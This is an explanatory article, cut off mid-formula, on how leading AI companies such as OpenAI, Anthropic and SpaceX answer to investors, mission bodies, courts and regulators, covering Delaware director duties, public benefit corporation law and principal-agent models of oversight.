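# How AI companies answer to both investors and regulators

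## Who can hold an AI company to account?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and the rocket company SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, in 2026. The work is expensive, so the companies take money from investors, who expect a return. SpaceX's capital spending on AI reached $12.7 billion in 2025, up from $5.6 billion a year earlier, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The companies also answer to public authorities, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a further overseer inside their own structure. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of Anthropic's.

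OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Researchers who doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) had just raised more than $107 billion from the public and from firms such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX's IPO in June had raised about $75 billion. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026).

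### What accountability means

Accountability is having to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose a consequence, such as removal, a lawsuit, a fine or a ban. A company is therefore accountable "to society" only if a particular court, agency or group of voters can make its managers answer for their decisions.

Responsibility differs from accountability. People are responsible for a decision when it is theirs to make, whether or not anyone can act on how they make it. OpenAI's published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it then requires. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman is responsible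 for that decision, but how far he is accountable for it depends on who can question him and what they can do next.

Transparency means that outsiders can see what a company does. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its public tax filing for 2024, and a scholar of nonprofit accountability drew attention to the change in The Conversation in February 2026. A reader of a tax filing can publicise such a change but cannot reverse it or penalise anyone for it. Accountability still depends on transparency, because people with the power to act need to know when there is something to act on. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well these companies are governed because they have to make so little public.

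Someone can have a great deal of control over a company while answering to almost nobody. In July 2025, Musk told investors in his car company, Tesla, that he wanted enough control to keep it on a good course but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. At SpaceX, he does have enough control to prevent his removal, because only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as CEO or chairman, and he owns nearly all of those shares.

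A board with the legal right to remove a CEO may be unable to make the removal last if staff and funders take the CEO's side. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed CEO Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence about how boards handle dangerous models.

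### What shareholders, directors and managers decide

Shareholders elect a company's directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. As a board, the directors appoint and dismiss the CEO, set the pay of top executives, approve major plans and oversee how managers carry them out. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. Managers run the business from day to day. At an AI company, they decide how much computing power to buy, which tests to run on a new model and, usually, when to release it.

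Power over a CEO normally passes through the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard professor of corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that the board normally decides whether to remove a CEO, and a controlling shareholder who disagrees replaces the board. Anthropic's trust also acts through the board. It can elect and remove directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the company's share prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, directly.

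The decision that matters most for safety, whether to release a model, may never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on this decision.

### What investors and regulators can do

An investor can vote, take a board seat, write conditions into a contract, sue, or refuse to put in more money. The usefulness of each tool varies widely by company.

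Ordinary shareholders' votes count least where founders hold shares with extra voting power. The class A shares that SpaceX sells to the public carry one vote each, while its class B shares carry ten. Musk had around 94% of the class B shares and roughly 85% of all votes in May 2026, according to Mint. A large investment does not guarantee a board seat either. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

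Contract terms gave OpenAI's investors more leverage. According to The Conversation, those who supplied $6.6 billion in late 2024 stipulated that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI did so in October 2025, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to change, but it may not have been decisive, because OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting a structure that made fundraising easier.

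Lawsuits can give even a tiny shareholder some power. The owner of nine Tesla shares sued over Musk's $56 billion pay package and in 2024 persuaded a Delaware judge to cancel it, though the state's Supreme Court restored it in late 2025. SpaceX has made a similar case very unlikely. Texas, its legal home, lets a company block suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 3% of SpaceX is worth about $45 billion. SpaceX also sends disputes to private arbitration and restricts class actions.

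Investors' remaining leverage is that anyone can decline to buy new shares, which puts pressure on a company that depends on repeated funding rounds. That pressure probably weakens for a while after a very large share sale such as Anthropic's.

Regulators can demand information, require audits, impose fines, ban a product or practice, and sue. They don't need shares to do this, and a founder who holds a majority of the votes cannot block them. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. But a regulator needs a law that covers the conduct, and it often learns of a problem only after the product is in use. The American agencies that oversee AI companies also do not choose the companies' directors.

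Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company, where CEO Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes, pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. When a company pays from its own funds, all shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings, including the activists who had asked for change.

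### Two forms of split governance

Split governance divides power over a company's management between investors and people or bodies with a public duty. One form is shared control, in which the company's own structure includes a mission body, a charity or trust that can appoint directors to protect the company's public purpose. The other is outside supervision, in which investors have all the control and a public authority supervises the company.

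Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic share control with whoever holds a separate right to appoint directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public purpose. PBC status does not split control by itself, because the directors decide how to weigh these interests and shareholders elect the directors unless the company arranges otherwise.

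The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the business when the restructuring closed in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. That stake entitles it to about a quarter of any rise in the company's value, while special voting rights allow it to appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at any time. The scholar writing in The Conversation confused ownership with the power to appoint directors by reading the 26% stake to mean that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

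*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that Anthropic's founders and lawyers created a special class of shares, held only by the trust, with the right to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. By November 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven. The company's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so the trust shares control with the founders much more than with people who bought stock on the Nasdaq.

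Few companies have tried anything similar. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had installed mission guardians able to override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count evidently leaves out companies that a nonprofit simply owns, such as *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a public benefit corporation that belongs to the Lenfest Institute. Even if those companies are included, there is only a short record by which to judge shared control.

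Shared control also depends on the guardians having some distance from the business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. At OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, where, Aprill said, it is hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the business's board only as a non-voting observer. The people who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, both came from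 finance, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*.

Only outside bodies supervise Google, Meta and SpaceX. Founders have most of the votes at all three and other shareholders have little say, so it is only loosely true that investors control these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have mission bodies, but they also have outside supervisors, because a mission body does not exempt a company from any law.

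The difference would matter if a company wanted to release a model that some of its staff considered dangerous. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could halt the release even if the model met the company's safety thresholds, and the foundation could replace directors who resisted. At SpaceX, directors who objected would depend on Musk's votes for their seats. Only a court or a regulator could make an objection that he could not override, and only if some law applied.

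### The attorney general's two roles

A state attorney general (AG) is a US state's chief legal officer, and the office belongs to both forms of split governance.

American states have their attorney general (AG) supervise charities, because a charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for straying from its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often the public at large. The charity responsible for OpenAI's mission is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the AGs of both states could negotiate over the company's 2025 restructuring. In a memorandum of understanding with California's AG, who agreed not to object in return, OpenAI accepted conditions on who appoints the directors and what the safety committee may stop.

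The AG also enforces consumer law and other general laws against any company that does business in the state. These laws apply to Google and Meta as much as to OpenAI. The AG can act against an ordinary company only if it has broken a law, but a charity's directors may have to explain a decision that has harmed no customer if it departs from the charity's purpose. Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not have to seek comparable approval when it designed its trust.

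This kind of supervision depends on the official's willingness to use it. The scholar in The Conversation argued that both AGs had let OpenAI's board abandon its safety mission, and pointed out that the MOU does not show whether California's AG knew the mission statement no longer included "safely". Voters in both states elect their AG, so they can hold the AG accountable, but they also judge the AG on many other matters.

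### Six companies compared

The table covers the five American companies and Alibaba, a listed Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. The supervisors include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors; and the European Commission, which oversees general-purpose AI models on the EU market.

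| Company | Legal form | Who elects most directors | Shares listed? | Main public supervisors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (since October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of them (November 2026) | No; listing possible in 2027 (November 2026) | AGs of California and Delaware, FTC, European Commission (2026) |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC (October 2026) | Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven (November 2026) | Yes, Nasdaq (since November 2026) | SEC, FTC, state AGs, European Commission (2026) |
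| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation (2025) | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes (end of 2024) | Yes, through Alphabet, Nasdaq (since 2004) | SEC, FTC, Justice Department, state AGs, European Commission (2026) |
| Meta | Delaware corporation (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, through a majority of votes (April 2026) | Yes, Nasdaq (since 2012) | SEC, FTC, state AGs, European Commission (2026) |
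| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas corporation (May 2026) | Elon Musk, through class B shares (May 2026) | Yes, Nasdaq (since June 2026) | SEC, FTC, state AGs, European Commission; aviation and communications regulators for rockets and satellites (2026) |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands company (2025) | Shareholders, who vote on nominees; the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, may nominate a majority (2025) | Yes, New York (since 2014) and Hong Kong (since 2019) | Cyberspace Administration of China, China's market regulator, securities regulators in Hong Kong and the US (2026) |

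Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX are all controlled companies under Nasdaq's rules, which means they are listed companies in which one holder or group has the votes to elect most directors. The source of control differs. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) traces it to Musk's shares, and at Meta it comes from Zuckerberg's. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) attributes Anthropic's status to the trust. A controlled company need not have a majority of independent directors or independent committees on pay and nominations, although SpaceX must still have a fully independent audit committee (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*, 2026). In a 2024 study, insiders made up a majority of the board at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large American companies. Meta has kept an independent majority even though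 it doesn't have to, but Zuckerberg has the votes to remove those directors.

Like Anthropic's trust, Alibaba's partnership is a small body with a special right to shape most of the company's board. However, the partners are Alibaba's own senior managers and have no separate duty to the public. Alibaba has outside supervision from the Chinese state, and the insiders whom the state supervises also choose who may stand for most board seats.

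## What must directors do when profit and safety conflict?

Directors' duties come from the law of the state where their company is incorporated, which is Texas for SpaceX and Delaware for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet. Delaware's Court of Chancery decides company disputes without a jury, and the losing side can appeal to the state's Supreme Court.

Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues them. The test is usually more lenient than the duty, so directors can fall short of their duty without a judge holding them liable.

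### The ordinary corporation

The directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for the benefit of its shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. The Court of Chancery explained this rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), before turning to the different rule for public benefit corporations (PBCs).

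The best-known example is eBay v. Newmark, a 2010 case about the classified-ads site Craigslist. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who held most of the shares, ran the site largely as a community service and charged for few of its listings. They feared that eBay, which owned about 28%, would one day try to make the site more commercial, so they adopted a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. The court cancelled the plan because the two men had defended it as a way to keep Craigslist from ever putting its shareholders' wealth first, but it did not order Craigslist to charge more for listings.

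A board that gives a business reason for its choice is much safer. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence, which Cook described as close to recklessness. An ordinary board could therefore hold back a risky AI model on the grounds that an accident might bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke regulation. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they disclaimed the financial motive, which few boards do.

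Directors seldom have to pay damages for carelessness. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for breaching their duty of care, and most large companies' charters do so. Under such a charter, a shareholder seeking damages from directors personally has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

Directors have less freedom when they sell control of the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company, they must seek the best price reasonably available, and a court checks whether they acted reasonably.

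Directors also may not break the law for profit. In April 2010, an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused the directors of letting managers put coal production ahead of safety law. Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote in 2011 that a director who knowingly causes a Delaware corporation to seek profit through illegal conduct is not loyal to it. But he refused the shareholders' request to block Massey's sale to a competitor. The rule against knowingly breaking the law does not apply when a product is dangerous but lawful, as an AI model that fails only its developer's own tests may be.

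### The oversight duty

Directors can also be liable for harm they never approved. Their oversight duty requires them to set up a system for detecting serious legal and safety problems and to heed its warnings. It is called the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million following a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit in 1996, and called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

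In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its reports. In both cases the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Bad faith is hard to prove, but a charter clause that excuses carelessness does not excuse it.

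Most claims fail before trial. The suit is normally derivative, meaning a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Before gaining access to emails or witnesses, the shareholder must use specific facts to explain why the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. A board that received regular reports and responded to them in some way will usually get the case dismissed, even if the response was poor.

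Marchand v. Barnhill showed in 2019 that a claim can succeed at this stage. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and found no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. The company pointed to its food safety manuals and to government inspections of its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these did not show any effort by the directors themselves to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. It let the suit go ahead, and a lower court used the same reasoning in 2021 to allow a claim against Boeing's directors.

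For a company whose main product is an AI model, the model's safety is probably mission critical in the same sense. Kevin Frazier has observed that nothing seems to require Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on a release. This matters legally because directors who never received safety reports would be more exposed to an oversight claim than directors who read the reports and made a bad decision. The managers would be exposed too, because the Court of Chancery ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

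But courts have applied the duty of oversight mainly to illegal conduct, and Blue Bell had to follow food safety laws. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not a failure of oversight. An AI company's directors could argue that a dangerous capability is also a business risk if no law covers it. That argument gets weaker as legislatures pass AI safety laws. California, for example, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so ignoring a failed test could now be illegal.

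### Shareholders who own the whole market

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. If one company makes money by damaging the wider economy, these investors may lose more on their other holdings than they gain from it. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, sued Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors on this theory. He argued that the directors had pursued Meta's profits without regard to the harm its social networks did to its shareholders' other investments.

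The Court of Chancery dismissed McRitchie v. Zuckerberg in 2024, holding that directors must maximise the value of shareholders' stake in "the specific firm that the directors serve". If an AI company's model harmed banks and utilities, a pension fund that owned shares in all of them would therefore have no claim against the AI company's directors for its losses on the banks and utilities. The directors could still consider such harm where it threatened the AI company itself, for instance through lawsuits.

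### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are now publicly traded or plan to be soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*). A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to a 2023 post by its outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

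Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. It does not rank or weight the three. A board could give up a large profit to avoid a small danger to the public, or accept a danger for the sake of profit, and in either case claim to have balanced these interests.

The same section protects directors who make these choices. The law deems them to have met their duties if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict do not act in bad faith or disloyally by failing to balance the competing interests. A typical charter clause will therefore spare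 these directors from paying damages even if they did not balance those interests at all.

The people whom the balancing is meant to help cannot enforce it. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest, so someone harmed by an unsafe model could sue the company under ordinary liability law but could not sue its directors for failing to weigh that harm. Section 367 reserves balancing suits for shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. For companies listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

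Anthropic's listing made its directors much easier to sue. While the company was unlisted, a shareholder or group needed 2% of its stock to sue, which would be worth $30 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. Since November 2026, they have needed only $2 million of stock, or about one share in every 750,000. OpenAI is still unlisted, so the 2% threshold applies to it. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but an employee with a few million dollars in shares would have to join with other shareholders to sue.

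In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, an essay on OpenAI's duties, Latsonas (2026) wrote that Delaware's attorney general could also sue a PBC that strayed from its purpose. That is doubtful for the balancing duty, because section 367 bars plaintiffs without the necessary shares from bringing "any action" to enforce it. The attorney general has clearer authority over a charity that owns part of a PBC.

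Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

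Shareholders can also end the arrangement. Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed a two-thirds vote to give up its public benefit. Now the board can propose the change and a simple majority of the voting shares can approve it, as with most charter amendments, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

### No court has enforced the balancing duty

No reported Delaware decision has found that a PBC's directors failed to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's mission. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no case law directly addressed these directors' duties until July 2026. Cook then dismissed Drakes Landing, in which the shareholders wanted more money, not more attention to the company's mission.

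The company was MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. Its loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that already held about a quarter of its shares offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares at a price far below the last funding round's, which would raise their stake to almost 85%.

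One of the funds had placed two directors on MPower's board, and they did not vote. A committee of three other directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for better offers. Shareholders with more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal in March 2025 without one.

Cook ruled that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price when they sell control, because an exclusive focus on price would contradict section 365. He didn't have to decide whether a court should still check that the directors balanced competing interests reasonably, because the plaintiffs had failed to overcome the statutory protection. They conceded that the committee had no conflicts and complained only that it should have searched harder for a better offer. This complaint concerned the shareholders' financial interests, but not the other two interests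 the directors had to inform themselves about.

Late in the case, the plaintiffs argued that the committee had not balanced anything. Cook rejected this because the argument was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it. He noted that they could have asked to inspect the company's records but had not. Cook did not have to consider a complaint from a shareholder who could prove only that a board ignored safety. If later judges read his decision strictly, that complaint might also fail because it leaves out the shareholders' financial interests.

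Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, concluded that the protection works as a business judgment rule written into statute. They advised boards to record in their minutes that they had considered all three interests. The advice is sound for directors who did weigh them, but a board could also follow it as a formality, and a court would struggle to tell the difference.

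The protection extends beyond the directors. The plaintiffs had also sued the two funds for helping the committee breach its duties. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explained that there was no breach to help with, because the law deemed the committee to have met its duties. An investor that pressed an AI company's board to release a model early could probably use the same defence.

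### A charity's directors

A charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. They must still handle its money carefully, but the money is only a means to that purpose. Latsonas compares a charity to a woman who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library. She can deduct the costs of the trip but cannot keep any of the rest. If she has also promised her backers a profit, as a public benefit corporation does, whatever she gives the library reduces what they receive.

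OpenAI's 2015 charter used the stricter form, stating that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. The business that now builds the models is a public benefit corporation, but a condition OpenAI accepted in 2025 narrows the difference by requiring the business's directors to put the mission first on safety and security questions.

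Usually only a charity's own directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. Some states may let donors sue, but Delaware does not. As long as the attorney general is willing to enforce it, the purpose binds a charity's directors more tightly than the balancing duty binds directors of a public benefit corporation.

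### One failed safety test before three boards

Suppose managers tell a board that a finished AI model has failed one of the company's own safety tests because it gives usable help to people who want to break into a power grid's computers. A fix will take three months, and a customer will cancel a $500 million contract if the model is late. No law forbids the release, and no director has a conflict of interest.

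| Legal form | What the board must do | What it may do | Who can sue the directors, and for what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | Inform itself and act for the company's long-term value | Delay or release, if it believes that the choice is good for the company | Shareholders, for bad faith, gross negligence or ignoring warnings |
| PBC | Inform itself and balance profit, the people affected and the stated purpose | Delay mainly to protect the public, or release after weighing the danger | Shareholders with 2%, or with $2 million of stock if the company is listed, for failing to balance; other shareholders on the same grounds as in an ordinary corporation |
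| Charity | Inform itself and put the charitable purpose first | Delay despite the cost, or release if it believes that this serves the purpose | The attorney general or a fellow director, for departing from the purpose |

An ordinary board can easily justify the delay, since an attack on a power grid could cost the company more than $500 million in damages and lost customers. The board would face legal trouble only if it announced that delay was bad for shareholders even in the long run and that it did not care. If it releases the model and an attack follows, shareholders might bring an oversight claim. But the directors received the warning and discussed it, so they would argue that they made a lawful business decision that turned out badly. They would probably win, unless the evidence showed they had not tried to deal with the danger at all.

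The PBC's board can delay the model's release without a financial justification, and can tell shareholders that they will lose $500 million to make the public safer. It can also release the model if it has considered what an attack would do to the people who depend on the grid. A shareholder who objects to either decision must own enough stock to sue, and must then show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have agreed with them. If the minutes record a serious discussion, the suit will very likely fail.

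A charity that ran the model itself could not release it just because the contract was lucrative. Its directors could argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that a less careful developer would otherwise win the customer. Judges generally defer to a charity's directors on how to pursue its purpose, so either argument might succeed if made honestly. But the attorney general, unlike a member of the public, could ask for the evidence behind it.

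Three changes to the facts would matter more than the legal form. If a statute required the company to follow its own safety rules and those rules forbade the release, no board could knowingly approve it. If the customer had a representative on the board, that director should stay out of the decision, as the funds' two representatives did at MPower. If the managers released the model without telling the directors, the question would be why the board had no system for learning of failed tests.

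### Does the PBC form only permit safety?

In the example, the PBC's board was free to choose safety and almost as free to choose the contract. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars doubt the PBC form for this reason. They also consider it nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes the public into account. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely" and that boards have a lot of leeway in reporting their own success.

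Section 365 requires PBC directors to weigh safety, but it does not require them to choose it over profit. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) correctly wrote after Drakes Landing that directors "can and must balance" the three interests. Directors who want to obey the law will take that duty seriously, but reluctant directors, whom the duty is meant to restrain, have little to fear from a court.

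Drakes Landing gives a better answer to the charge of redundancy. An ordinary board that is selling control must take the best price, even if the highest bidder plans to cut the safety team. Cook quoted Strine's point that such a board cannot consider which bidder would be the most responsible owner. A PBC's board can consider this, and for an AI company the choice of a new owner could matter more than any single release. But sales of control are rare, and the permission makes little difference if the directors prefer the higher price.

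Defenders of the form also see the wide discretion as its purpose. Simmerman and colleagues wrote that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so she has a professional interest in the form's success, but the reasoning is plausible. If courts will accept either choice, the decision depends on who sits on the board, and a mission body can appoint people who care about safety.

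*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* questions whether this is enough. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that listed companies tend to drop their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to make it more profitable by doing harm. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the harm accept the offer. Directors who want to keep their jobs then adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder can.

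The chapter argues that at AI companies the pressure on directors comes less from ordinary shareholders than from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so its staff had a great deal to lose. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without it. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them all jobs. The chapter concludes that public benefit corporation (PBC) status would probably not have prevented this, because it protects directors from lawsuits, and the staff and Microsoft could apply pressure without suing.

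The account fits how quickly Altman returned, but the chapter describes its claims about motives as speculation. Staff may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a decision that the board barely explained. The chapter also predates Anthropic's share listing. Ordinary shareholders, whom the chapter treated as almost no threat to the missions of private AI companies, now own part of Anthropic, although the co-founders' votes limit what these shareholders can do.

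The statute already lets a company make its PBC status more binding. Its charter could provide that a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty even when the directors have no conflict of interest, which would expose them to damages. Its charter or bylaws could also require it to publish its benefit report every year and have an outside body certify its record. Shareholders would still be the only ones who could sue over the balance, but they would have more evidence and more to gain.

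## How does having two overseers change a decision?

Delaware law usually leaves directors free to choose safety or profit, so the choice depends heavily on who can reward or punish the people making it. Economists study such relationships with principal-agent models, in which a principal wants an agent to do something but cannot fully observe the agent's work, so it relies on rewards and penalties. In the simplest version, shareholders are the principal and a manager is the agent. An AI company's managers have at least one more principal, because regulators can also penalise them.

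### One agent with several principals

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) provides the standard model of this situation and distinguishes two ways an agent can come to have several principals. In delegated common agency, the principals choose the same agent, as when several manufacturers sell through one broker. In intrinsic common agency, the agent's decisions affect parties who already have the power to influence those decisions, as when several government agencies tax or regulate one firm. An AI company and its regulators fit the intrinsic type. Shareholders count as a single principal even when they disagree, because they decide managers' pay collectively through company procedures.

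Each principal in the model announces a payment or penalty for each possible result, without coordinating with the others. The principals see the result but not what the agent did to produce it. The agent cares only about the combined total, so each principal can cancel out another's offer and add its own. If a regulator threatens a manager with a $1 million penalty for a bad result, investors can restore the manager's incentive by paying the manager $1 million more when that result occurs.

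Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals always pay the lowest total that would induce the agent's action. But the action is often worse for them as a group than the one they would have chosen together. When the agent dislikes risk and is choosing how hard to work, each principal typically weighs only its own share of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of motivating that effort. Suppose that more careful testing is worth $10 million to two principals, split equally, and that managers would need $7 million in extra pay to do it. Acting together, the principals would pay for it. Acting separately, each compares its $5 million with the full $7 million and decides against it. If five principals split the same gain, each would weigh only $2 million against the $7 million.

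The model does not fit AI companies perfectly, because regulators do not pay bonuses and do not set penalties to make money for themselves. But it gives a reason to doubt that having more overseers always means more pressure to be careful.

One remedy in the paper is an intermediary who receives all the principals' offers and is the only one who deals with the agent. A company's board is in a similar position, since shareholders and mission bodies both influence managers through it. The remedy works only if the principals cannot approach the agent directly, and at AI companies they can. Regulators can penalise a company without the board's consent, and Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI in 2023 by offering to hire its staff.

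### Effort goes to what is measured

Overseers also find some of a manager's tasks easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discussed proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

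In their model, a principal who can measure one task but not the other should reward the measured task at the rate

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

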